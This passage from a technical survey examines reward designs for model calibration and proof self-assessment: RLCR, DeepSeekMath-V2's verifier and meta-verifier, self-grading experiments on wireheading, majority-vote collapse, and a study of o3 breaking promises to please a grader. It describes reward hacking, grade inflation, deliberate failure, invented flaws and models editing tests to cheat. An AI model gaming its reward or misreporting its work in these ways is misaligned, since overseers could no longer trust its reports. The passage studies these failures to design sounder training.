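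There are two ways to strengthen the incentive. One is to give the Brier term less weight. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to search for information and tried a weight of 1/3, with which a right answer earns at least 2/3 more than a wrong one at the same confidence. The other is a reward they designed in which every right answer earns at least 1 and every wrong one at most 0. This reward has separate calibration weights for right and wrong answers, and stating its true confidence maximizes a model's expected reward only if the two weights are equal.

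The other is separate credit, in which Ma and colleagues apply the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer, and a calibration reward only to the confidence. Their model reached 41.6% on AIME 2024 and an average accuracy of 60.8% across the five benchmarks, with slightly better calibration than RLCR. When they combined the rewards again, average accuracy fell to 57.3%. The comparison shows that separate credit helped with their own reward. That reward uses absolute instead of squared error, so RLCR's theorem does not cover it.

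Damani and colleagues took a model already trained to answer questions and rewarded only its calibration. Accuracy fell to 0%, because nothing discouraged empty answers. When they applied the same reward only to the analysis and the stated confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0%. The calibration error was then 0.08, higher than the 0.03 they got by training answering and calibration together with RLCR.

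### What the theorem assumes

The theorem compares answers whose stated confidence matches their chance of being right, but a model usually starts training overconfident. If it states confidence *q* in an answer that is right with probability *p*, its average reward is *q*(2*p* − *q*). This is negative when *q* is more than twice *p*, so the model would earn more by giving a blank answer with a confidence of 0, for which the reward is 0.

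Qwen2.5-7B seems to have started in this position. A model's average RLCR reward is its accuracy minus its average Brier score. On held-out questions like those in the HotpotQA training set, the untrained model had an accuracy of 30.4% and a Brier score of 0.57, for an average reward of −0.27. It could have raised this to 0 by giving up and stating zero confidence. Instead it learned to state lower confidences and answer better, and its reward rose to about 0.25. The theorem guarantees that this outcome is better, but it doesn't guarantee that training will reach it.

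*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) shows how much the path of training can matter. Its models could either attempt a checkable answer or make an unchecked claim that was always rewarded. In one experiment, attempts at first received 5% less reward than the claim. All four runs drifted towards the claim, then recovered as the attempts improved. In four other runs, attempts started with the same average reward, but the reward was random, so the model could not increase it by improving its attempts. All four collapsed. The paper did not test RLCR, but an overconfident model faces a similar race between learning to state honest confidences and learning to give up.

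The optimiser can also change what behaviour the reward encourages. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) shows that when a model forecasts uncertain events, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards pushes the model towards overconfidence, even under a proper scoring rule. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis to events with more than two outcomes and find that subtracting only the group's average reward does not cause this distortion. Damani and colleagues left out the division in RLCR.

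A policy that is optimal in training may still be badly calibrated on other datasets. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the HotpotQA-trained model was right 12.1% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.34, so its confidence was mostly too high. On CommonsenseQA, it was right 91.3% of the time with an error of 0.30, so its confidence was mostly too low.

Finally, the theorem requires ground truth during training. RLCR trains the model to state the probability that the grader will accept its answer, so any errors in the grader also affect the stated confidence. If the model graded its own answers instead, it could raise its reward by accepting every answer, which is always-yes collapse.

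## DeepSeekMath-V2: proofs that come with their own assessment

RLCR needs an answer key, and mathematical proofs rarely have one. Two correct proofs of the same theorem can look entirely different, and a flawed proof can still reach a true conclusion. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a verifier model to replace the answer key. In this system, released in November 2025, a generator writes a proof and then assesses it, and the verifier grades both the proof and the assessment.

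### Training the verifier

The team collected 17,503 problems from the Art of Problem Solving website, favouring olympiad problems that ask for a proof. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote candidate proofs, and mathematicians scored a random sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and one with a fatal error or critical gap got 0.

The team then used reinforcement learning to train a verifier on these scores. The verifier writes an analysis that lists any flaws and ends with a score. If the output has the right format, the reward is 1 minus the difference between the verifier's score and the expert's.

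This reward allows a shortcut. A verifier that correctly gives a bad proof a score of 0 earns the full reward even if the flaws it lists do not exist. Invented flaws make the verifier hard to trust and would mislead a generator that tried to repair the proof.

In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewarded verifiers only for reaching the right yes/no verdict, so even a random guess earned a reward about half the time. Early in training, approvals were shorter than rejections, because an approval has no flaw to explain. GRPO normally averages over the length of an output, which gives each token of a short output more weight, so training amplified these superficial approvals. Repetitive or malformed reasoning also earned a reward whenever it ended in the right verdict. Once such text appeared, severe degradation often followed within 5 to 10 training steps. The researchers changed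 the length weighting and withheld the reward when another model judged the reasoning incoherent, but that model did not check the mathematics.

DeepSeek's remedy was to check the mathematics in the verifier's analyses. Experts graded a set of these analyses, and the team used the grades to train a *meta-verifier*, which checks whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's new reward multiplies the accuracy of its score by the quality of its analysis, so the reward is zero when the score is correct but all the reported flaws are invented.

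On held-out proofs, the average quality of the analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores given to the proofs stayed as accurate as before. Since training had rewarded analyses that the same meta-verifier rated highly, some of the gain may not reflect better analyses.

The meta-verifier also checks only the flaws that an analysis reports, and it is instructed to accept an analysis that reports none, even if the proof has obvious flaws. Only the reward for an accurate score penalises missed flaws, and it can do so only if the proof's label is right.

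### Rewarding the proof and the assessment together

At first, the generator's reward was the verifier's score for the proof. When the team prompted the generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to rate the proof as correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. A reward for the proof alone does not discourage this, because a false assessment does not lower the reward.

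The team therefore changed the reward to

*R* = format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of self-assessment × quality of analysis).

The format term is 1 if the response has the required parts and 0 otherwise. The verifier supplies the proof score and also grades the analysis, since it has learned meta-verification too. The accuracy of the self-assessment is 1 minus the difference between the generator's score for its own proof and the verifier's. If proofs are either correct or flawed and the analysis is sound, there are four cases:

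| Proof | Generator's verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "correct" | 1.00 |
| Correct | "flawed" | 0.76 |
| Flawed | "flawed" | 0.24 |
| Flawed | "correct" | 0 |

The formula assigns joint credit, since the whole response gets a single reward. An accurate assessment earns 0.24 whether the proof is good or bad, so the only protection against deliberate failure is that 0.24 is small compared with the 0.76 available for the proof.

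The prompt also encourages the generator to be honest. It states that the worst possible response is a wrong solution presented as correct, and warns, "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!" Some of the generator's honesty may therefore come from these instructions rather than the reward.

### Why deliberate failure earns less

Suppose the generator solves a problem with probability *p* when it tries. A blank page with the verdict "flawed" earns 0.24. If the generator makes a real attempt but still reports it as flawed, it earns 0.76 when the proof is correct and 0.24 when it is not. The average is

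0.76*p* + 0.24(1 − *p*) = 0.24 + 0.52*p*.

The attempt therefore earns more than the blank page even if the generator cannot tell whether its proof is right. If the generator can always tell, the attempt earns 0.24 + 0.76*p*.

If the proof has weight α and the assessment has weight β, an attempt that the generator reports as flawed earns β + (α − β)*p*. When α is at least β, this is never less than β, the reward for a blank page. The RLCR theorem relies on the same principle, that a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one with the same stated confidence.

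Swapping the two weights would reverse the incentive. The table shows average rewards for a problem the generator solves 30% of the time.

| Strategy | DeepSeek's weights | Weights swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempt, verdict 80% accurate | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Serious attempt, always "flawed" | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Serious attempt, always "correct" | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Blank page, "flawed" | 0.24 | 0.76 |

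With DeepSeek's weights, a serious attempt earns more than a blank page even if the generator's verdicts are only 5% accurate. If the weights were swapped, the verdicts would have to be more than 90% accurate. The lenient model from the first section did better with a blank page when solving and judging counted equally, but with DeepSeek's weights it would earn 0.31 for a serious attempt and 0.24 for a blank page.

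This result also holds with the intermediate score of 0.5. For any self-assessment, raising the proof by one level adds 0.38 to the reward and subtracts at most 0.12 for a less accurate self-assessment. An almost complete proof with an accurate self-score of 0.5 receives a reward of 0.62, compared with 0.50 if the generator gives it a perfect score.

However, the generator that prompted this design was overconfident. If it always says "correct", it earns *p* on average, which is less than 0.24 on hard problems. It can earn more by admitting that its proofs are flawed, or by giving up and saying so. The first option earns more than the second, but training might reach the second first. If three of the four outputs in a group are serious but failed proofs labeled correct, and the fourth is a blank page with an honest verdict, only the blank page gets a positive advantage.

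### Flaws that the generator cannot find

The calculation so far assumes that the generator's analysis of its proof is sound. A sound analysis is easy to produce for a blank page, where the flaw is obvious. In a long proof with one subtle error, the generator may report an error but place it in the wrong step, and the report then receives little or no reward.

Let *m* be the average quality of the analysis when the generator correctly reports a flaw. If the generator makes a serious attempt but always calls it flawed, it earns 0.76*p* + 0.24*m*(1 − *p*) on average. This is less than the blank page's 0.24 when *p* is below about 19% if *m* is 0.5, or below about 4% if *m* is 0.9. Giving the proof more weight than the assessment is not always enough to make a serious attempt earn more than a blank page. The quality check stops the generator from inventing flaws, but it also makes deliberate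 failure more rewarding relative to a serious attempt on problems where real flaws are hard to find.

The quality check can also encourage overclaiming. Suppose a proof deserves 0.5, and the generator detects signs of a gap but cannot locate it. If it scores itself 0.5 and describes a nonexistent gap, it earns 0.38. If it scores itself 1, it earns 0.50, because the meta-verifier's rules accept an analysis that reports no flaws. This fits the prompt, which tells the generator to give itself full marks only if it cannot find any issues. A self-score of 1 therefore means that the generator found no flaw. Unlike the confidence that RLCR trains, it does not measure how likely the proof is to be correct.

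A serious proof can use up the limit of 128,000 tokens, while a blank page needs almost none. The formula doesn't penalize length, but on a problem that the generator solves 2% of the time, an attempt that it reports as flawed earns only about 0.01 more than a blank page. Even a small length penalty could cancel that advantage.

Shao and colleagues report no deliberate failures. They also do not explain how they chose the weights 0.76 and 0.24 or report any runs with other weights, so the only support for these values comes from the formula.

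### How independent the verifier is

The generator cannot raise its reward simply by approving its own work, because its self-score counts only if it agrees with the verifier's. This blocks the direct route to always-yes collapse. But the verifier and the generator are close relatives:

1. In each round, the team first trains the verifier.
2. The generator starts as a copy of that verifier and then learns to write proofs.
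3. After the round, the team combines both skills in one model through rejection fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate selected outputs. The next verifier starts from this combined model.

Retraining the verifier each round helps it keep up as the generator improves. But the two models descend from the same model, so they are likely to miss similar errors. If the verifier misses a certain kind of error, proofs that contain it earn full marks, and training does not discourage the generator from making it.

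Expert scores could correct such errors because they come from outside the training loop, but in the last two rounds the team replaced them with automatic labels. The verifier analyses each new proof many times. When an analysis reports a flaw, the model checks it several times as a meta-verifier and accepts the analysis if most checks confirm the flaw. The proof's label is the lowest score any analysis gave it, provided enough accepted analyses gave that score. If no analysis finds a legitimate flaw, the label is 1. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts when they are available.

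Repeating the analysis works well for flaws that the verifier sometimes detects. If each analysis has an independent 10% chance of finding a flaw, all 64 will miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But if the verifier never detects a certain flaw, more analyses do not help. The proof gets a label of 1, and the next verifier learns to accept the error. The meta-verifier cannot prevent this, because it only checks reported flaws. Shao and colleagues say that the automatic labels "aligned well with expert judgments" in quality checks, but they give no figures.

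Later studies suggest this concern is justified. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, describe a similar system that NVIDIA built from three versions of its Nemotron 3 Ultra model. They tested these versions as verifiers on 300 proofs, accepting a proof only if it got full marks on every check. A jury of three models from other companies supplied the reference scores.

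| Verifier | Checks | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Version trained by reinforcement learning | 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Version fine-tuned on proofs and checks | 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both trained versions | 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |

Combining the two trained versions removed most of the remaining false approvals, because each caught errors that the other missed. But the combination also rejected four out of five correct proofs. Two proofs that the jury marked down still passed. One had only a minor formal slip, but the other relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample refutes its conclusion. Each of the three versions gave that proof full marks in all eight of its checks, so requiring agreement among all 24 checks would not have caught the error.

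Models from different companies can also make the same grading mistakes. At the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), NVIDIA's verifiers and the outside jury of models both estimated the system's total at about 32 points, but the official graders gave it 30. The difference came entirely from two problems where both sets of models gave too much credit to proofs that earned only one point each.

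Yang and colleagues found something similar when they labelled training data. They kept a proof only if five judgements by three models from different companies all agreed, then had people check samples from each source of proofs. Of the 30 sources they audited, 12 failed because human judgements did not match the models' often enough. In the 18 that passed, agreement averaged 94.3%. DeepSeek's labels come from a single family of models, so regular human audits would be at least as important there.

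Models also remain less consistent than expert graders. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to problems from the 2025 US olympiad and had two experts grade the resulting 48 proofs. The experts agreed with each other more closely than any of the 20 tested models agreed with the experts. The test is small, and planted errors may differ from the ones a generator makes.

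Developers can make the check on the analysis more independent by using another company's model. In the training recipe from *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b grades the analyses of a verifier built on a different base model. The verifier receives 0 for a wrong verdict and 0.5, 0.75 or 1 for a right one, depending on how well its analysis matches.

### What the results show

DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for university students in which the best human score was 90. On the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four of the six problems and earned partial credit on another.

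To get these results, the model wrote 64 proofs for each problem and analysed each proof 64 times. It then used the analyses to revise the best proofs, stopping when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the final proofs, so the scores do not depend on the model's own verdicts. The scores show that one model can both write and check proofs well, but not that the self-assessment reward made this possible.

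Another experiment tested the self-assessments more directly, using problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist. The generator made 32 separate attempts at each problem and could revise each attempt up to seven times. The proofs it scored highest were much better than average, so its self-scores contain useful information. However, DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs, and it might overlook the same flaws as the generator.

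The same caution applies to a comparison in which DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 of DeepSeek's own problems. DeepSeek's verifier again did the grading, and DeepSeekMath-V2 was the only one of the three models trained to score well with a verifier of this kind. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside test in which Gemini 3 Pro graded proofs on IMO-ProofBench, a benchmark of olympiad problems. DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 57.9%, close to Gemini 3 Pro's own 58.7%.

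Shao and colleagues report no comparison with a generator trained without the self-assessment reward, or with one rewarded separately for its proof and its assessment. They observed that the earlier generator overclaimed, which is a reason to add the reward, but they don't say how often it overclaimed before or after the change.

### Later systems without the self-assessment reward

NVIDIA's system is the closest successor. Moshkov and colleagues largely follow DeepSeek's reward design, but set the weight on the proof to 1 and the weight on the self-assessment to 0. They do not explain the change or compare the two versions. Under their reward, a flawed proof gets no reward whether or not the generator admits the flaw. This removes the incentive to write a flawed proof on purpose and admit it, but also removes the penalty for claiming that a flawed proof is correct.

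Overclaiming may matter less in their system because it uses separate verification prompts to judge every proof. When each version of the model ran the whole search alone, the one trained with this reward scored 180 out of 210 on 30 test problems, compared with 162 for the original model. The full system scored 30 points at the 2026 IMO, one more than it needed for a gold medal. Strong proof writing therefore does not require a self-assessment reward, but the study does not report whether the generator's claims about its own work became less honest without one.

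The choice of training problems also makes very low success rates less common. Moshkov and colleagues used only problems that the original model had solved in one to three of four attempts. If they had kept the self-assessment reward, this selection would have reduced the advantage of submitting a blank page, which is greatest on problems the model almost never solves.

Qu and colleagues say that DeepSeekMath-V2 is difficult to reproduce because DeepSeek did not release its training data or reward functions. They taught a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate 7,500 of DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs, then trained it by reinforcement learning with a fixed outside grader. The grader followed a marking scheme for each problem and rewarded only the proof. An experienced evaluator on the team examined a sample of the results and found no clear evidence of reward hacking.

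On IMO-ProofBench, this small model scored 40.0% with a single response and 54.0% when it used DeepSeek's procedure of writing, checking and revising. So a model can benefit from checking its own work even if reinforcement learning never rewarded it for accurate self-assessment. However, the small model may have learned some of this skill by imitating DeepSeekMath-V2.

Other developers also teach checking through imitation. The training data for *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) includes about 410,000 examples of writing proofs and 400,000 of verifying them, all generated by a DeepSeek model. The fine-tuned version of Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from 236,360 verification examples and 52,016 meta-verification examples. This kind of training doesn't reward a model for submitting a blank page that is easy to judge, because the model learns from a fixed set of examples.

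For its most demanding tests of *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek added a check that does not rely on a language model's judgement. The system writes proofs in ordinary language, keeps those that pass self-verification, and uses them to guide an agent that writes a formal proof in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. The system scored 120 out of 120 on the 2025 Putnam this way. If self-verification approves a flawed draft, the agent may waste effort on it, but Lean will not accept an invalid proof.

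## Models paid by their own grades

In DeepSeekMath-V2, the generator is rewarded for scoring its own proof only if its score agrees with the verifier's. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, used no such check and made the model's grade for its own answer the whole reward.

*Wireheading* means tampering with how reward is measured instead of earning the reward. The word comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains stimulated themselves compulsively instead of seeking food. Africa and Ting treat it as a special case of reward hacking.

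Their paper uses "coupling" to mean that a model's verdict on its own attempt sets the reward for that attempt, and it calls the remedy "decoupling". This kind of coupling is almost the opposite of quality coupling, in which the reward for a verdict depends on how good the attempt is.

### Three ways to use a grade

Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: deciding whether a film review is positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. They compared three conditions:

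| Condition | Does the model grade its answer? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | Ground truth |
| Honest | Yes | Ground truth |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade, from 0 to 1 |

("Honest" is only a label, since nothing in that condition rewards honest grades.)

Training lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. In each round the model wrote an answer and, in the last two conditions, a grade. The advantage was the reward minus a running average of earlier rewards, and the same value applied to both the answer and the grade.

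### Why the top grade always wins

The paper's lemma covers any task that continues over many steps. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ, below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that one action, *w*, manipulates the measurement so that the reward is always 1, and that it is available in every situation. Ordinary work earns at most *r* on average, where *r* is less than 1. Then *w* is always better than ordinary work:

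1. Choosing *w* at every step earns 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). No policy can earn more, because 1 is the highest possible reward.
2. Doing ordinary work once and then acting as well as possible earns at most *r* + γ/(1 − γ).
3. The difference is at least 1 − *r*, which is positive.

When a model grades itself, *w* is any answer followed by a grade of 1. The reward is simply the grade, so this case hardly needs a general lemma. Because the reward does not depend on the answer, the model gains nothing by improving its answers or deliberately failing. The lemma therefore predicts inflated grades but not worse answers.

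Less skilled models also have more incentive to inflate their grades. A model that grades itself accurately and is right 90% of the time would gain 0.1 on average by always giving itself full marks, while one that is right 20% of the time would gain 0.8.

### What happened to grades and answers

On summarisation, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summarisation, it was about 0.92 when the grades set the reward and about 0.55 when they had no effect on training. For sentiment, it was about 0.20 when the grades set the reward and close to zero or negative when they did not.

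The Honest condition isolates the effect of basing the reward on the model's own grade. It uses the same two-step prompt as Selfgrade and also trains on both the answer and the grade. But the answer determines the reward before the model writes the grade, so the grade cannot affect the reward, and the updates to the grade cancel out on average. The 0.55 is therefore mostly overconfidence that training did not encourage, and the further 0.37 comes from basing the reward on the grade.

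Some of that 0.37 probably reflects worse summaries rather than higher grades. If the Honest model's accuracy was about 0.20, as in the Control condition, the fall to 0.05 accounts for 0.15. The experiment does not show why accuracy was so low, because Selfgrade both rewards high grades and stops rewarding good answers. A condition with random rewards would show how much accuracy falls when the reward merely contains no information about the task.

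The "accuracy" of a summary is also a rough measure. Africa and Ting used ROUGE, which counts the words or phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. Even a good summary rarely scores close to 1, because the same content can be worded in many ways. If a model gives a decent summary 0.75 and its ROUGE score is 0.20, the model appears overconfident by 0.55, but the two scores may just be on different scales.

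Africa and Ting suggest that inflation is worst on ambiguous tasks because manipulation looks more attractive there. But the same pattern could arise because grades cannot exceed 1, which limits inflation to 1 minus the accuracy. A model that classifies 80% of reviews correctly and always gives itself full marks has an inflation of only 0.20. The low figure for sentiment is therefore not evidence that the models graded themselves more strictly.

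Mistral still got 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward that add up, but the Selfgrade reward has no term for accuracy. Mistral may have kept a skill it already had. It may also have learned from its grades while right answers still got higher grades than wrong ones, since joint credit reinforces whatever answer comes before a high grade. Once every grade is 1, learning stops, as in always-yes collapse.

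Results from two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, trained briefly on simple tasks, are weak evidence of how large models would behave. Africa and Ting note that a larger model might resist inflating its grades or might inflate them more subtly.

### Where a model's own verdict has worked

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, found that self-judging can also harm a model in longer training on harder problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 competition problems from the DAPO collection, using the model's own judgement as the reward. Its average accuracy on six benchmarks fell from 25.7% to 13.4%.

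An experiment in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) had much better results. Two small Qwen3 models were trained on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Each model wrote a solution, then judged it in response to a separate prompt, and earned the reward if it answered "yes". Around step 200, the rewards matched the solutions' actual correctness less often, as if the model had started to exploit its own grading. The match then recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising.

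Countdown solutions are hard to find but easy to check, because checking one takes a single calculation. He et al. regard this kind of reward as external to the model, but the model still gives the verdict, which depends on how well it follows instructions. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model succeeded with only one of two verification prompts. A version already trained to follow instructions succeeded with both, and its accuracy rose from above 60% to above 80%.

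The separate prompt may also have helped, if the trainer did not reinforce the verdict along with the solution. Africa and Ting's models did not have this protection.

However, easy checking is not always enough. Tan and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic with its own judgement as the reward, and its accuracy rose from 41.5% to 48.3%. Accuracy reached 93.2% when the reward was based on true answers instead.

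### Agreement as a grade

A model can also grade itself without writing a verdict. The trainer samples many answers to the same question, treats the most common one as correct, and gives a reward of 1 to every answer that matches it. Adding self-praise to a single answer cannot raise its reward, because the reward depends only on whether it matches the most common answer. But the same policy produces all the answers, so it can learn to raise its reward by giving the same answer every time, even if that answer is wrong.

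This works at first because the most common answer is right more often than a typical single answer. The rewards match those from an answer key when the most common answer is right, but otherwise the model is rewarded for a wrong answer and penalized for any correct ones. Suppose the correct answer is 15, but four of eight rollouts answer 12, three answer 15 and one answers 9. The average reward is 0.5, so each 12 has an advantage of +0.5 and each 15 has an advantage of −0.5.

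*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar et al., 2025) tested this reward on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 32 answers per question. At its peak, the model's accuracy on three held-out competition benchmarks was roughly double what it was before training. For two of the three training sets, this peak matched that of training on true answers. When trained on the harder DAPO problems, the model at first matched one trained on true answers, but its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while training on true answers continued to help.

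The collapse came with a sudden jump in the model's reward. Afterward, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This policy is optimal under the reward because when every rollout gives the same answer, every rollout matches the majority.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a milder collapse, after which models trained on the majority answer performed about as well on programming and general knowledge tests as before. It suggests that the models learned to put a consistent wrong answer in the box at the end, while most of their reasoning kept its structure. If so, the damage is less general than Shafayat and colleagues' examples suggest, though the final answers are just as useless.

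### Why agreement turns into collapse

He et al. prove that, for a single question, the policy converges on the majority answer if that answer stays the same throughout training and each update makes it more likely. A KL penalty with weight β holds the policy near its previous version. Fully optimising the reward under this penalty multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, a majority answer that starts at 40% would rise to 64% after one round, then 83%, then 93%. In practice, each round makes only one update and moves the probability only part of the way.

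This theorem does not explain why accuracy falls. A model that settled on its first majority answer to every question would be as accurate as a majority vote, which usually beats a single answer. Accuracy can collapse only if the majority answers change. One plausible cause is that the model learns a habit that earns reward across questions, such as always ending with the same number.

Results on small training sets support this explanation. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on between 32 and 16,384 problems. The model remained stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. In another run, they trained it on 32 problems for which the majority answer was nearly always wrong. The model became confident in those wrong answers, yet its scores on two other benchmarks improved. When there are only a few problems, the model can settle on an answer to each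 one separately, but training on thousands of new problems rewards a general rule for making its answers agree.

On larger sets, changing the training settings only delayed the collapse, and even the most stable combination failed after about 1,000 steps. Other rewards based on the model's confidence also failed. When the reward was the probability of the whole output, the answers became very short, because every extra token lowers that probability. When the model was rewarded for low average uncertainty per token, it filled its answers with repetition, which is easy to predict.

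### Paying for confident mistakes

Tan and colleagues examined which errors in the reward do the most harm. They found that self-derived rewards mainly err by overpaying for mistakes, especially ones the model makes confidently. (They also use "coupling", in their case for how closely the reward follows the model's own preferences.)

In one experiment, a small model was trained on arithmetic with rewards for matching the majority answer, and some of those rewards were corrected using the answer key. Without corrections, the model scored 57.6%. Rewarding every right answer that had gone unrewarded raised the score to 74.8%. Removing the reward from every wrong answer instead raised it to 96.0%, and removing only 30% of those mistaken rewards raised it to 75.4%.

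The comparison is somewhat uneven. Majority rewards contain errors only when the majority is wrong, and in those groups the rewarded wrong answers normally outnumber the unrewarded right ones. Correcting every reward given to a wrong answer therefore changes more rewards. But in a separate experiment with artificial errors, Tan and colleagues kept the total amount of error constant, and rewarding wrong answers was still worse than failing to reward right ones.

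The next table shows their main results on competition mathematics. The last column gives the share of problems where at least one of eight answers was right.

| Reward | Average accuracy | At least one of eight right |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| The model's own judgement | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Match with the majority | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Tan and colleagues' method, RLER | 37.5% | 52.8% |
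| True answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |

The majority reward raised average accuracy, but fewer problems had at least one correct answer among the eight. A trainer who tracked only average accuracy would miss this loss, which leaves less for later training to build on.

RLER trains two copies of the model, each on its own half of the questions, and takes the majority answer across both. When the combined vote is less certain, minority answers get more partial credit and the trainer uses fewer of the majority answers. At the end, the trainer merges the copies into one model. In the main experiment, RLER came within 1.4 points of training on true answers, but on arithmetic a version with four copies reached only 71.5%, compared with 93.2% for training on true answers. The copies all start from the same model, so a mistake they share still becomes the majority answer.

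### Ways to delay or prevent the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **Stop early.** Accuracy on different test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so a small set of questions with known answers can show when to stop. They used 1% of the DAPO problems.
- **Freeze the labels.** The original model votes on every question once, before training, and those answers serve as a fixed key. Training was then much more stable, and the model performed about as well as with updated labels.
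- **Use easier questions.** Training on the easiest third of DAPO delayed the collapse, and accuracy was comparable to training with true answers on the full set. Choosing questions by how strongly the model's answers agreed worked without an answer key.

Freezing the labels removes the shortcut most directly, because giving the same answer to every question no longer changes what counts as correct, but it doesn't correct labels that were wrong from the start. Only early stopping uses information from outside the model, and it does so to choose a checkpoint, not to correct rewards.

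Another approach is to reward unusual answers. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026), the bonus has to exceed a threshold that depends on the group size *G*. A simple version of the bonus, which gives each answer *c* times the negative logarithm of its share of the group, shows why. If all the rollouts but one agree, the one that disagrees receives *c* ln *G*, while each of the others receives 1 + *c* ln(*G*/(*G* − 1)). The disagreeing rollout receives more when *c* is above 1/ln(*G* − 1), or about 0.37 for a group of 16.

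This threshold applies if the trainer adds the bonus before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A bonus added afterwards needs a coefficient two to three times as large. In a test on 500 mathematics problems, adding the bonus before the division prevented collapse and kept more correct answers among the samples, though single answers became less accurate. Hwang and Hwang also prove that exploration which treats all answers alike cannot change how they rank by probability, so it can keep a correct minority answer from disappearing but cannot make it the most probable one.

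Later safeguards still base the reward on the model's own answers, so agreement among those answers doesn't guarantee that they are right. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one such safeguard, TTRL-Guard, which intervenes when correct answers begin to disappear from the vote, before a wrong majority takes hold.

### Grades that do not pay

Africa and Ting warn that separating grades from rewards may not stop more capable models from inflating their grades. A model that understands its situation could inflate them to win people's trust, influence whether a company releases it, or affect what data a later model trains on. Their experiments do not show this, since the inflation in the Honest condition has simpler explanations.

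Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI have found evidence for a related tendency. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether the behaviour of OpenAI's o3 depended on what it believed a grader would reward, using versions of the model from different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

They fine-tuned two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. The documents described the preferences but not how a model acts on them, so the copies had no example to imitate. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for the task. The table shows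 how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more on the grader's supposed preference. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a test that tempted the model to falsify reports. As training went on, the model also sided more with the grader on coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Its choices changed much less in conflicts between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, so it had not just become more responsive to authority in general.

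Training that rewards cheating can strengthen a model's tendency to adopt the style its grader prefers. On short programming tasks, an ordinary gpt-oss-120b shifted its style towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average, while a copy that had learned to cheat by editing its tests shifted by 86 points. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 2 points for the ordinary model and 15 for the copy that had learned to cheat.

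Neither the documents nor the tests rewarded the model for pleasing the grader, yet its behaviour followed what it believed the grader wanted. Similarly, a model that believes graders like high self-assessments might inflate its own grades even if no reward depends on them. Højmark and colleagues did not test self-grades, and their evidence of a trend comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks. Their measure also does not distinguish between a model that seeks approval for its own sake and one that seeks it to gain something later, and it is the second motive that worries Africa and Ting.

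The dependence on beliefs can also make a model more honest. When the documents stated that the grader rewards honesty, the late version broke its promise less often than the early one. Ignoring a model's grades removes the direct reward for inflating them, but unlike confession training, it gives the model no reason to make them accurate.

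## Soft-SVeRL: a shared grader that learns to say yes

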